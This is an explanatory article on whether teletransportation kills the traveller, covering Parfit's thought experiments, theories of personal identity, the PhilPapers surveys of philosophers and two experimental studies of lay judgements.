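# Does teletransportation kill? Survey and experimental evidence on what people believe

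## What is teletransportation, and why is it unclear whether the traveller survives?

Teletransportation is an imagined form of travel in which a machine scans a person, destroys the body and builds an exact replica somewhere else out of new matter. It may never be possible, but philosophers discuss it because it separates things that stay together in ordinary life. The person who steps out at the destination has the traveller's memories, character and plans, but none of the traveller's matter. Whether that person is the traveller or someone new who resembles a dead person depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing over time, which philosophers call the question of personal identity.

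Science fiction made teletransportation familiar but didn't settle how it works. Edmonds (2025) remarks in *Thought experiment 12* that Star Trek fans cannot agree whether the Enterprise's transporter takes Captain Kirk's molecules apart and reassembles them or scans him and makes a copy. The machine that philosophers discuss makes a copy.

### Parfit's two cases

The standard version comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who tells it in the first person. The narrator, who has only ever travelled to Mars by spaceship, which takes several weeks, enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. He loses consciousness, and a scanner records the exact state of every cell in his brain and body, destroying the cells. A radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes, where a machine called the Replicator builds an exactly similar brain and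 body out of new matter. About an hour after the narrator pressed the button, someone wakes up in a cubicle on Mars, and it seems to him that only a moment has passed. He remembers his wife, who often uses the machine, grinning at his nerves over breakfast, and he still has the shaving cut on his upper lip.

This man would believe he was the traveller, and so would everyone who met him. Parfit reports that some science fiction readers regard the machine as the fastest way to travel, while others think that the traveller died when he pressed the button and that the man on Mars is someone else.

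Later in Parfit's story, after several years and many trips, the narrator presses the button and stays awake. An attendant explains that the New Scanner records his blueprint without destroying him, and that within the hour he can talk to himself on Mars by intercom. But it has also damaged his heart, and he will die in a few days. The man on Mars tries to console him by saying that he loves the narrator's wife, will help bring up the children, and will finish the book the narrator is writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, and the earlier one Simple Teletransportation. In the Branch-Line Case there plainly seem to be two men. When one pinches himself the other feels nothing, and the man on Mars will outlive the man on Earth by forty years.

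### Two ways of being the same

The word "same" can mean numerical identity or qualitative similarity. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. A woman of sixty is numerically identical to the girl in her old class photograph, however little they look alike. Qualitative similarity is being alike in features. Two new coins may match in every detail, but they are still two coins. When a man says he will be a different person after his wedding, people understand him to mean a qualitative change rather than his death. The story stipulates that the man on Mars is qualitatively similar to the traveller but leaves open whether he is numerically identical to the traveller. Parfit argues that people have numerical identity in mind when they worry about their own future.

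### What three theories say about the traveller

On the psychological view, a person survives if their mind continues. In the seventeenth century, John Locke tied identity to memory by holding that a person today is whoever had the past experiences he now remembers. This fails because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and memory is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives a standard counterexample, in which an old woman remembers being a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the old woman has forgotten her whole youth. By the memory test, she is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, yet she is not the student. Later philosophers therefore turned to psychological continuity, in which overlapping links of memory, belief, intention and character connect a person over time. The man on Mars has these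 links to the traveller. If the links must have their normal cause, a brain that goes on existing, the traveller dies, but if any reliable cause is enough, the traveller wakes up on Mars.

The biological view, or animalism, holds that a person is a living human organism and survives as long as that organism stays alive. Survival therefore requires bodily continuity, the continued existence of the same living body. On a related view, which Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, it is enough that sufficient brain survives. The scanner destroys both body and brain, so on either view the traveller dies, whatever the newcomer remembers. Shoemaker and Tobia, in *Personal Identity*, present a good argument for animalism. An animal is sitting in my chair and thinking, so if I am not that animal, two thinkers are in the chair having the same thoughts. But suppose surgeons swap two people's brains. According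 to Shoemaker and Tobia, most people would say that the person with my brain owns my house and has a right to the money I lent, while animalism implies that I remain with the rest of my body.

On the further-fact view, a person's survival is a fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, and a complete record of cells and memories could leave it out. Belief in souls is the best-known version, though some philosophers hold the view without believing in souls. The view does not settle whether the traveller survives, because continuity may be evidence of survival but does not guarantee it. The further-fact view fits a strong conviction that if the person who wakes up tomorrow is in pain, either I shall feel that pain or I shall not. Parfit describes this conviction in *The Unimportance of Identity* and then rejects it. A problem for the view is that nobody could find out whether the further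 fact held, because the man on Mars would believe that he was the traveller either way.

### The argument that the traveller survives

In *You Survive Teletransportation*, Hidalgo starts from the idea that an ordinary body already does what the machine does, only more slowly. An adult's cells are on average about seven to ten years old. Some gut cells last about five days, and the heart replaces around half of its cells by the age of fifty. Atoms are replaced faster still, and Hidalgo guesses that virtually all of them are gone within a few years. If people survive that, he argues, they survive the machine, because the only difference is speed, which should not decide whether someone lives or dies. Hidalgo concedes that it is unclear whether human adults grow new neurons, so for the brain the argument has to rest on the atoms.

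To isolate the effect of speed, Hidalgo compares two year-long trips to Titan, a moon of Saturn. On one, a spaceship carries the traveller in a coma while normal metabolism swaps all the body's atoms. On the other, a faulty machine takes the comatose traveller apart bit by bit and builds the body on Titan at the same pace. Suppose that after six months 70 per cent of the matter is new on both trips. Hidalgo sees no percentage at which change could turn into replacement. He is also not worried that the traveller's body on the second trip is in two places for a while, since people survive the loss of a limb that doctors later reattach.

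This argument is hard to answer for anyone who thinks that new matter kills the traveller, but animalists do not think that. The body on the spaceship remains a whole living organism throughout the year as new atoms join it, much as a wooden ship in Parfit's book remains one ship while repairs replace all its timber over fifty years. Halfway through the slow teletransportation, part of a body is on Earth and part is on Titan, and it is doubtful that any living organism is there. An animalist can therefore accept all of Hidalgo's figures and still refuse to be teletransported. Hidalgo concludes only that the machine is as good, or as bad, as ordinary survival. He allows that a reader who cares nothing for replicas might conclude that ordinary survival matters less than it seems to.

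### The argument that the traveller dies

The argument that the traveller dies starts from Parfit's New Scanner case, where the original walks out of the cubicle alive and the man on Mars is somebody else. The man on Mars is made the same way in both of Parfit's stories, with a scan, a signal and new matter. If he is a different person from the original while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make them the same person.

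In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit adapts a more general argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams to teletransportation. Suppose the signal reaches both Mars and Io, a moon of Jupiter, and technicians in each place build a replica. The two replicas are different people, so they cannot both be the traveller, and since they came about in the same way, neither is. Yet the relation between the traveller and the replica on Mars is the same whether or not anyone builds the one on Io. So the replica on Mars is not the traveller even when he is the only replica.

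Defenders of the psychological view usually reply by adding the condition that a later person is the traveller only if nobody else has an equal claim. This avoids the contradiction, but it implies that if the technicians on Io build their replica a week late, the traveller lives on Mars for that week and then ceases to exist, and the people around him notice nothing. Williams thought it absurd that a person's existence should depend on what happens to someone else millions of miles away. Parfit agrees that this is a problem for theories of identity, and takes it as a reason to think that identity matters less than people suppose.

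### Fission

Tying survival to the brain does not resolve the uncertainty. In a case that Parfit calls My Division, a man is one of identical triplets, and his two brothers' brains are beyond saving. Surgeons halve his brain and put one half into each brother's body. People have survived with only one working hemisphere, so if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, it seems clear that the man would survive. But both transplants succeed, and each patient wakes up with the man's memories and character, believing that he is the man. In fission, as philosophers call this, the original is gone and two equally good continuers remain. A teletransporter that sent one signal to two planets would produce the same result without surgery. Below, the man is A and the two patients are B and C.

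- A is B, since B has everything that would have made him A if the other transplant had failed.
- A is C, for the same reason.
- B is not C, since they are two men, who could play tennis against each other.

If A is both B and C, transitivity makes B and C one man, so the three statements cannot all be true. Each way of avoiding the contradiction has a drawback. If A is neither patient, then a double success killed him, and a philosophy lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the natural objection that having more "you-ish stuff" around cannot turn survival into non-survival. Choosing one patient over the other is arbitrary. The American philosopher David Lewis held that both survive because two people had shared the body all along, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork.

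Parfit thinks the question is empty. Once we know who has which half of the brain and what each man remembers, we know everything, just as we can know all about the 1881 split in the French Socialist Party without deciding which of the new parties, if either, was the old one. He thinks the best description is that neither patient is A, but that to regard this as death is to "confuse two with zero". In his view, what matters is that someone will be psychologically continuous with A. Similarly, he thinks being destroyed and replicated by the teletransporter is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica is the traveller.

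### Why people's judgements entered the debate

All these arguments appeal to what we would say about a case, and some philosophers distrusted that method from early on. W. V. Quine doubted that our words have any force in circumstances so unlike those we made them for. Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* that imagined cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves and also govern how we think of our actual lives. Parfit (1971), *Personal Identity*, had already opened with cases that he thought fell outside the criteria "we actually use". Parfit (1987) adds that most people who imagine such cases have definite convictions and are not merely baffled. *The Unimportance of Identity* states most explicitly that the cases reveal "not what the truth is, but what we believe". Parfit thought that some of these beliefs were false.

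A philosopher cannot find out what most people believe by consulting his own reaction. Weaver and Turri make this point in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. We learn what makes a wolf a wolf from biology, not from thought experiments. If philosophers defend their own thought experiments as a guide to the criteria that people apply, they are making a psychological claim, which may be wrong. Weaver and Turri's example is the one-person-one-place rule, that a person can be in only one place at a time. Many philosophers have taken this rule to be part of our concept of a person, and the argument from the New Scanner relies on it. Researchers can test whether people accept the rule by giving them the story and asking where the traveller is. There was reason to expect surprises, since Williams had described what is arguably the same operation in two ways and drawn opposite reactions.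 Philosophers were also divided when polled.

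## How do professional philosophers answer?

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 on central questions in philosophy, including one about the teletransporter. They ran both surveys through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research. They hoped to leave a record for future historians and to provide data on what philosophers believe, since philosophers often make claims about their colleagues' views. When they asked philosophers in 2009 to guess the results, the guesses were quite inaccurate. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the more popular answer is more likely to be true.

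### The question and the options

In both years the whole question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?", with no description of the case. Respondents had to know already what philosophers mean by a teletransporter, and to infer from "new matter" that the machine does not reassemble the traveller's original atoms. When the first results came out, the physicist Sean Carroll (2009) noted in a science blog post, *Who Are You?*, that the question gave no further detail, and he reconstructed the case himself. In his version someone steps into a box, lights flash and sparks fly, and "you" (his quotation marks) rematerialise in another box.

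Respondents in 2009 could accept survival or death, or lean toward either. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists ten other responses: accepting both answers, rejecting both, accepting an intermediate view, accepting another alternative, calling the question too unclear to answer, holding that there is no fact of the matter, being agnostic, being insufficiently familiar with the issue, choosing "other", and skipping the question. The editors counted all ten as "other". They randomised the order of the questions and of the options, so neither answer always came first.

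PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the list for 2020, uses the same wording, but the form gave respondents more ways to answer. They could write in an alternative view, or judge each option separately by accepting it, rejecting it, or leaning toward or against it. For example, PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, a page in an online directory of philosophers, shows one respondent's answer to a related question about copying a mind into a computer. The respondent leaned toward the view that persons would not survive this, and was neutral on the view that they would.

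Because of answers like that one, the editors calculated two percentages for each option. The inclusive figure counts everyone who accepts or leans toward the option, including people who gave a combined answer. The exclusive figure leaves out combined answers.

### The results

In 2009, PhilPapers surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, Britain and continental Europe. According to its *Preliminary Survey results*, 337 (36.2 per cent) chose survival, 290 (31.1 per cent) chose death and 304 (32.7 per cent) chose "other".

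In 2020 the editors invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23 per cent) completed the survey. The teletransporter was among the 40 main questions, which went to everyone. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* leaves out the 210 people who skipped this question or were not familiar enough with the issue. Among the remaining 1,575, more people this time accepted or leaned toward death (631, or 40.1 per cent) than survival (555, or 35.2 per cent), and 390 (24.8 per cent) endorsed neither.

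Bourget and Chalmers warn readers not to compare these two results, so the apparent shift toward the view that teletransportation kills may not reflect a change in philosophers' opinions. They drew the 2009 population mainly from ranked departments. In 2020 they invited all regular faculty in six English-speaking countries whose philosophy departments granted bachelor's degrees and had at least four members. They also invited philosophers elsewhere who published in English and worked in departments of similar size. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once. Finally, the 2009 percentages include skipped and "insufficiently familiar" responses under "other", while the 2020 percentages leave them out, which raises the share of every remaining answer.

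The difference in counting explains much of the apparent rise in votes for death. With the 210 excluded respondents added back, the 2020 figures are 31.1 per cent for survival, 35.4 per cent for death and about 33.6 per cent for "other". The vote for death is then about four points higher than in 2009, rather than nine. All 1,785 respondents divide as follows.

| Answer in 2020 | Respondents | Share of all 1,785 |
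|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 548 | 30.7% |
| Death only | 625 | 35.0% |
| A combined answer that endorsed survival, death or both | 12 | 0.7% |
| Endorsed neither | 390 | 21.8% |
| Skipped, or insufficiently familiar | 210 | 11.8% |

The inclusive and exclusive counts imply that only one of the twelve people who gave combined answers endorsed both survival and death.

The 390 who endorsed neither do not share a view, and calling them all undecided would misdescribe many of them. Some wrote in an alternative or rejected both options. Others chose "agnostic", "too unclear to answer" or "no fact of the matter", which PhilPapers classes as neutral. An agnostic may well think that one of the two answers is right without knowing which. Someone who sees no fact of the matter thinks there is nothing to know, which is close to what Parfit thought about the man whose brain halves go to his two brothers.

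Most respondents knew the teletransportation case. On that question, 210 skipped it or were unfamiliar with the case, compared with 714 for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a reliable predictor has filled. The figure was 49 for the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. Philosophers also agreed much more about the trolley problem. In 2020, 63.4 per cent would divert the trolley and 13.3 per cent would not.

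### Did opinion change between 2009 and 2020?

The editors measured change with two comparisons that avoid these problems. The first used 100 departments picked in 2020 to resemble the original 99, mostly by their place in a ranking. These departments had 2,407 philosophers, of whom 648 completed the survey. The second used philosophers from the 2009 target group who also responded in 2020, wherever they worked by then. Both comparisons used only exclusive answers and counted skipped questions as "other", as in 2009.

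| | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparable departments** | | | |
| Survival | 36.2% | 36.0% | −1.7 |
| Death | 31.1% | 34.3% | +1.7 |
| Other | 32.7% | 29.7% | |
| **Same people** | | | |
| Survival | 39.5% | 35.9% | −2.2 |
| Death | 32.9% | 33.8% | +2.2 |
| Other | 27.6% | 30.3% | |

The editors' main measure of change is swing, the change in an answer's relative strength between surveys. Relative strength is the answer's percentage minus the average percentage of all the answers on offer, excluding "other". At the comparable departments in 2009, survival had 36.2 per cent and death 31.1, an average of 33.65, so the relative strength of survival was 2.55. In 2020 the two answers had 36.0 and 34.3 per cent, an average of 35.15, so the relative strength of survival was 0.85. The swing was therefore 0.85 minus 2.55, or −1.7. This measure has the advantage of ignoring changes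 that affect every answer equally. If more people skip a question one year and all the answers lose three points, the swing is zero.

A swing of 1.7 points is small. The ten largest swings at comparable departments ranged from 3.1 to 7.5 points, and the ten largest for the same people also started at 3.1. Most swings in that second group were under two points, which fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. The group's swing on the teletransporter was slightly over two points. Survival lost 3.6 points, while death gained only 0.9 and "other" gained 2.7. These are net figures, so more people may have switched, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out.

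At the comparable departments, survival still led in 2020, by 1.7 points, or about eleven people out of 648. The lead for death in the full results must therefore come from the philosophers the editors added by widening the survey. Of the other 1,137 respondents, roughly 28 per cent chose survival and 35 per cent chose death. The comparable departments have a larger share of philosophers based in Britain and of philosophers in the analytic tradition, the dominant style in English-speaking countries, and a smaller share who believe in God. Any of these differences might matter. The order of the two answers depends on which philosophers are asked, and neither answer had a majority in any version of the count.

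### Copying a mind into a computer

The 2020 survey added a question about a related case: "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" An emulation is a computer program that reproduces the brain's workings. Of the 1,016 philosophers who gave an answer other than "insufficiently familiar", 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned toward survival, 54.2 per cent toward death, and 18.4 per cent toward neither. By contrast, no majority favoured death in the teletransportation case.

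The two samples differ because the editors assigned the uploading question to a random sixth of respondents and let the others answer it if they wished. People with a special interest in the topic might therefore have distorted the result, but there is little sign that they did. Counting skipped answers in the total, 24.7 per cent of those assigned the question chose survival and 51.7 per cent chose death, compared with 25.0 and 49.4 per cent of everyone who saw it.

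Still, philosophers who think a person survives uploading also tend to think a person survives teletransportation. Among the 806 people who answered both questions, Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of 0.65, on a scale from −1 (the answers are exact opposites) through 0 (they are unrelated) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). Only four pairs of answers in the survey are more strongly correlated, including belief in God and the belief that a designer explains why the universe is suited to life.

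A philosopher can believe that people survive teletransportation and still deny that they survive uploading. The teletransported replica has a living brain like the traveller's, and almost nobody doubts that such a brain can think and feel. The emulation runs on a computer, so believing that the person survives in it requires believing that a computer can have a mind. In 2020, only 39.2 per cent of the philosophers who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Answers to this question correlate with answers about uploading, with a coefficient of 0.36. The answer that uploading is death may therefore reflect doubt that computers can have minds and have little to do with personal identity.

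### Theory and verdict

Respondents in both years also chose among theories of personal identity. In 2020, 43.7 per cent accepted or leaned toward the psychological view, 19.1 per cent toward the biological view and 14.9 per cent toward the further-fact view, while 26.6 per cent endorsed none of them. The psychological view, which most naturally implies that the traveller survives, had more than twice the support of either rival. If philosophers simply applied their theories, one would expect survival to be the more popular answer.

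Respondents cannot all have applied their theories this simply. The psychological view had 705 supporters, but only 555 people voted for survival, so at least 150 supporters of the psychological view did not vote for survival. The biological view had 308 supporters and the further-fact view had 240, for a total of at most 548 people, while 631 voted for death. At least 83 of those who voted for death therefore hold neither view.

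A philosopher can consistently believe both that a person survives if their mind continues and that the machine kills. Some versions of the psychological view require the mind to continue through the same brain, which the scanner destroys. The survey uses one label for these versions and for those that allow the mind to continue through any reliable cause.

A follower of Parfit, who separates identity from what matters in survival, has a different difficulty with the question. If "survival" means being the same person, she may hold that there is no fact of the matter. If it means keeping what matters, she can vote for survival. Philosophers outside the three camps can also choose survival. One respondent whose answers are public on PhilPeople accepts that persons survive uploading but, on personal identity, wrote in "conventionalism", the view that what counts as survival depends partly on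 people's practices and attitudes.

PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* table for 2009 gives a coefficient of 0.375 between the psychological view and survival of teletransportation. This was the tenth strongest correlation between any two answers that year, but it is modest, since only about 14 per cent of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other (0.375 squared). The pair does not appear in the editors' list of the strongest correlations for 2020, which stops at 0.35, so the correlation was presumably a little weaker by then. The editors calculated the coefficients differently in 2020 and surveyed a wider population, so the drop may not reflect a real change.

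Support for the psychological view and for survival of teletransportation also moved in opposite directions over time, though they should have moved together if philosophers' answers about the machine followed from their theory. Between 2009 and 2020, comparable departments moved 3.0 points toward the psychological view, while survival lost 1.7. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the psychological view gained 2.4 points and survival lost 2.2.

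The editors also checked whether answering one question influenced answers to the other. A philosopher who has just endorsed the psychological view might feel some pressure to choose survival, and one who has just chosen death might hesitate to endorse a theory that seems to imply survival. Bourget and Chalmers tested this pair and eight others where they suspected such an effect, and found no significant difference in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. The method can detect an effect, since the proportion of philosophers who would divert the trolley differed by almost twelve points depending on whether they had already answered a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers may have settled views on teletransportation, or they may not think their theory commits them to a verdict.

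### Do any groups of philosophers answer differently?

Apart from the theory of identity, very little in the survey predicts how philosophers answer the teletransporter question. The 2009 table shows a few weak correlations. Answering "death" correlated with the A-theory of time, on which the present moment is objectively special (0.145). Answering "survival" correlated with the Humean view of the laws of nature, on which laws only summarise regular patterns in events (0.143). Each correlation accounts for about two per cent of the variation, which is too little to support much of an explanation. One possible link is that Humeans about laws are suspicious of anything beyond the observable pattern, and may be equally suspicious of a self beyond the continuity of body and mind.

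In 2020 the editors looked for connections between every answer and the respondents' region, nationality, year of birth, gender and area of specialisation. They listed connections with coefficients down to about 0.1, and none involved the teletransporter question. Some related questions showed weak connections. British philosophers were slightly more inclined to the biological view (0.12), and specialists in the philosophy of religion were more inclined to the further-fact view (0.16). Specialists in decision theory were more inclined to think that a person survives uploading (0.15), while specialists in the philosophy of religion (−0.13) and in medieval and Renaissance philosophy (−0.16) were less inclined to think so.

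Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists with other philosophers on each question, leaving out the "other" answers, and do not list the teletransporter among the significant differences. Metaphysicians, who study personal identity more than most, were less likely than non-specialists to support the psychological view (52.1 per cent against 62.1 per cent). Philosophers of mind were more likely than non-specialists to think that a person survives uploading (39.2 per cent against 31.9 per cent). A difference on the teletransporter would also be hard to interpret, because people's views can influence which field they choose, just as the field can influence their views. In the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent of specialists believe in God, against 17 per cent of other philosophers, and few would take this as proof that study produces belief.

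### Who took part

More than three quarters of the philosophers the editors invited in 2020 did not complete the survey, including 487 who had agreed to take part. If their views differ from those of the philosophers who did, the percentages are inaccurate for the profession as a whole.

The editors could partly check this, because they had a database of nearly everyone they had invited. They divided each group's share of the respondents by its share of the target population. The ratio was about 1.5 for specialists in metaphysics and epistemology and about 0.5 for specialists in particular traditions, such as Asian, African or continental philosophy. It was 1.12 for men and 0.77 for women. Among regions, Australia and New Zealand had the highest ratio, at 1.38. The editors then recalculated the results, giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from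 overrepresented ones.

This barely changed the answers about the machine. Counting everyone, including those who skipped the question, survival fell from 31.1 to 30.1 per cent and death from 35.4 to 33.7, so the gap shrank from 4.3 points to 3.6. The fall in both suggests that underrepresented groups were more likely to choose neither. Counted the same way, the psychological view stayed at 39.5 per cent.

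The correction covers only specialism and gender, and it relies on estimates of both. The editors inferred each philosopher's field from their publications, and gender by checking first names against United States census records. They did not adjust for region, because it had little connection with philosophical views. They think there are probably other biases they could not measure. One possible bias is that philosophers who regard imagined cases like the teletransporter as worthless may have been less willing to answer fifty or more multiple-choice questions. The survey would then miss some of the people most likely to reject the teletransporter question altogether.

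The results also reflect a particular philosophical culture. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, describe the respondents as English-speaking philosophers from around the world, but 1,004 of the 1,785 worked in the United States, and 1,430 placed themselves in the analytic tradition. The teletransporter case comes from that tradition. Neither survey can settle how philosophers trained in other traditions would answer.

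### What one line leaves open

A common complaint about the 2020 survey was that a respondent could often reasonably want more than one of the answers on offer, or none of them. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers agree. They had added options for combined and alternative answers to address this, but they admit that not everyone noticed these and that the form should perhaps have made them more prominent. Perhaps the most common objection was that the questions were skewed toward certain traditions, and some respondents from outside the analytic tradition felt alienated. The editors accept this too, but explain that they had trouble finding questions from other traditions that enough of the target group would know.

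The layout of the form may therefore partly explain why few respondents gave combined answers on the teletransporter. It is less clear that more prominent options would have changed the balance between survival and death, since respondents on either side could have wanted to qualify their answers.

A more basic problem is that the respondents may not all have been thinking of the same case. Hidalgo describes step by step what the machine does, whereas the survey question has only the words "new matter" in brackets. The question does not mention what happens to the original body or whether there is only one replica. Most philosophers probably assumed the standard version, in which the scanner destroys the original and a single replica steps out. But anyone who pictured Parfit's New Scanner, which leaves the original alive for a few days, would have had a good reason to say that the man on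 Earth faces death.

The survey also asked about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences they would like to have. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that there are many versions of the machine and that they left the details to the respondent. They also wonder whether they should have asked if it would be rational to enter, instead of whether the respondent would enter. The teletransporter question raises a similar doubt, because it is about what happens to the traveller and not about what anyone would do. A philosopher might answer that the traveller dies and still use the teletransporter, if he agreed with Parfit that being replicated is about as good as surviving. Another might answer that the traveller survives but go by spaceship instead, because he was only fairly confident.

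The published percentages also don't show how confident people were, because they combine those who lean toward "death" with those who accept it outright. For its comparisons over time, PhilPapers offers a weighted score, in which accepting an answer counts 100, leaning toward it 75, a neutral answer 50, leaning toward another option 25 and rejecting it 0. This score would distinguish a profession split between two firm camps from one in which most people are unsure, whereas a headline figure of 35 to 40 per cent could describe either.

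Finally, the votes don't show the reasons behind them. Of the 631 philosophers who chose death, some may think that the traveller dies because the living body is gone, some because the brain is gone, and some because a soul might not follow the signal to Mars. They would disagree about a machine that sent the brain itself to Mars and built only the rest of the body from new matter. Those who care about the brain would say that the traveller survives, but an animalist might still say that he dies.

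## Do people without philosophical training think a teleported traveller survives?

Two research teams have given lay participants a story with one traveller and one replica. In one experiment, 86 per cent of participants treated the replica as the traveller, but in the other at most 24 per cent did. Both teams used this story only as a comparison, because they mainly wanted to know whether people think one person can become two. The two stories differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused the gap.

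### Derek visits his wife on Venus

Weaver and Turri's first experiment uses a story set in 2450. Derek is on Earth, his wife is on Venus and his mother is on Mars. Feeling lonely, he enters the "Quantum Teletransporter" in his house and chooses to visit his wife. The device scans his body, records the exact state of his cells and brain, and sends the information to Venus, where it is turned back into physical form. A figure steps out in his wife's apartment. The two hug, and she says, "I'm so happy to see you!" At the same moment, Derek's mother hugs a delivery person who has brought her medication. Derek's house on Earth is now empty.

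Weaver and Turri recruited 100 United States residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half read this story (the Single condition), and the other half read a version with two replicas. Everyone then chose the best description of what had happened: Derek hugged his wife while someone else hugged his mother, Derek hugged his mother while someone else hugged his wife, someone else hugged both women, or Derek hugged both.

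In the Single condition, 86 per cent (43 of 50 people) said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother. When asked on the next screen where Derek was at the end of the story, most ticked Venus. With only 50 people, the true figure for the first question could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 93 per cent, which is a large majority in either case.

For participants who thought that Derek had died, the closest answer was that someone else hugged both women. That answer was not ideal, because it sounds as if one stranger hugged them both, when the replica hugged one and the delivery person hugged the other. The question about Derek's location let these participants express their view more clearly, because "nowhere" was one of the answers, but most people still answered that he was on Venus.

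Another worry is that the wife's greeting tells readers what to think. Weaver and Turri's sixth experiment included a single-replica story without it. Derek has left a shirt on Venus and trousers on Mars. He asks the machine to take him to his apartment on Venus and to notify his staff on Mars. A minute later, a man of Derek's height and weight steps out on Venus and collects the shirt, while a maid collects the trousers. Of the 52 people who read this, 85 per cent said Derek had retrieved the shirt, so the greeting cannot explain much of the first result.

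Some of these participants were not reading carefully, as ten of the 52 said that Derek had been on Mars as well as Venus, although only the maid was there. Weaver and Turri do not report any test of whether people understood the story, and such tests can matter a great deal on Mechanical Turk. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, a study of brain-transfer cases, recruited 1,517 participants there and dropped 784 for skipping questions or failing checks. Careless answers are unlikely to have inflated the 86 per cent, however, because people who pick at random from four options choose each about a quarter of the time, which would pull a high figure down.

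### Scientists "kill the original you"

In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) asked participants to imagine a future in which scientists can perfectly copy a person's body and brain. In the story, "you" visit a laboratory, where the scientists make a copy of you and place it in front of you. They then "kill the original you", and the copy wakes up immediately afterwards. Participants were asked "who do you believe is you?" at the end of the procedure, and could choose the original, the copy, neither or both.

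This was one of four versions in De Freitas and Rips's first experiment, which had 350 participants after they removed 27 for failing checks. In the plainest version with a killing, readers learned only that the scientists had inspected the copy and confirmed that its physical and psychological traits matched the original's. Of the 88 people who read it, 11 per cent said the copy was them and 13 per cent said both were. The other 76 per cent chose the original or neither.

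The last two answers exclude the copy, so anyone who gave them presumably thought that the procedure had killed them. The answer "both" is harder to interpret, because the original was dead by then. De Freitas and Rips suggest that some people meant it serially, as in "I once was the original, but now am the copy," which is what someone who believes that people survive teletransportation would say. Reading "both" this way raises the share who thought they survived from 11 to 24 per cent.

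The proportions changed considerably when De Freitas and Rips described the copy's experience. Their second experiment, with 262 participants, used three new versions of the story, and in all of them the scientists kill the original. In the first, participants imagined being the copy and seeing the world through its eyes. In the second, they read that waking up as the copy "feels just like you", except that you have somehow switched bodies. The third added that the copy looks back at the original body and cannot believe it was just there. De Freitas and Rips compared these with the plain version from the first experiment.

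| What participants read or did | People | The copy | Both | Original or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version: scientists confirm that the traits match | 88 | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Imagined being the copy | 99 | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| Read that the copy feels just like you | 84 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Read the full description, including having just been in the other body | 79 | 29% | 32% | 39% |

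With the full description, 61 per cent of participants identified with the copy in some way, compared with 24 per cent in the plain version. The share who chose "the copy" alone was fairly stable when the same description was combined with a killing, at about 37 per cent in the first experiment and 32 per cent in a third experiment.

It is less clear that the description changed anyone's mind about survival. It refers to the copy as "you" throughout and ends with "You feel like you are here, in the copy's body." Readers who accepted the story had little room to answer that they were dead. Even the mildest version included an instruction to imagine being the copy. Another weakness is that De Freitas and Rips did not rerun the plain version alongside the new ones, so they did not assign people at random between it and the others.

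Still, the effect matters for how philosophers tell the story. Parfit's readers follow the trip from the inside and get something close to the full description, while readers who watch scientists inspect a body get the plain one. A philosopher who finds survival obvious after reading Parfit may be responding partly to the narrator's point of view.

### Why the two results differ

The stories differ in many respects besides the word "kill", so that word may not be what put people off. The table compares Derek's story with the plain version of the laboratory story.

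| Feature | Derek's story | Laboratory story | Did either team test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes through the procedure | A man named Derek | The reader, "you" | No |
| What the replica is called | "A figure" | "The copy" | No |
| Fate of the original body | Readers learn only that the house is empty | Scientists kill the original | Only killing against leaving alive |
| Timing | The replica appears as Derek disappears | Original and copy are in one room before the killing | No |
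| Purpose | Derek is visiting his wife | None | No |
| How others react | The wife greets him as her husband | Scientists inspect the copy | Partly: 85% without the greeting |
| The question | Who hugged whom, then where Derek is | Who "is you" | No |
| Answer options | Four sentences about hugs, then four locations | Original, copy, neither, both | No |
| Likeness to Star Trek | A teletransporter | A copying procedure | No |

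De Freitas and Rips compared killing the original with leaving it alive. In the plain version with a living original, 87 per cent said that they were the original, 13 per cent said both, and nobody chose the copy alone. Killing the original raised the copy's share from zero to 11 per cent, as one would expect if people look for the best remaining candidate. Neither team compared the word "kill" with a milder account of the same event, such as the original vanishing during the scan, so their results can't isolate the effect of the word itself.

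The word "copy" may matter as much. Weaver and Turri complain that Parfit "somewhat tendentiously" calls the man on Mars his Replica, and they call the person who appears in their own story a "figure". But their story isn't neutral either, since saying that Derek took a teletransporter to Venus already implies that he got there.

"First or third person" can refer to two differences. One is whether the story is about the reader or somebody else, which neither team tested in a teletransportation case. In brain-transfer cases it seems to make little difference. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno saw the same pattern of answers whether they told those stories in the first person or the third. The other difference is whether readers learn what the replica's experience is like from the inside. De Freitas and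 Rips found that this had a large effect, but it cannot explain the gap between the two plain stories, because Weaver and Turri's readers never learned how the figure on Venus felt and 86 per cent of them still took him to be Derek.

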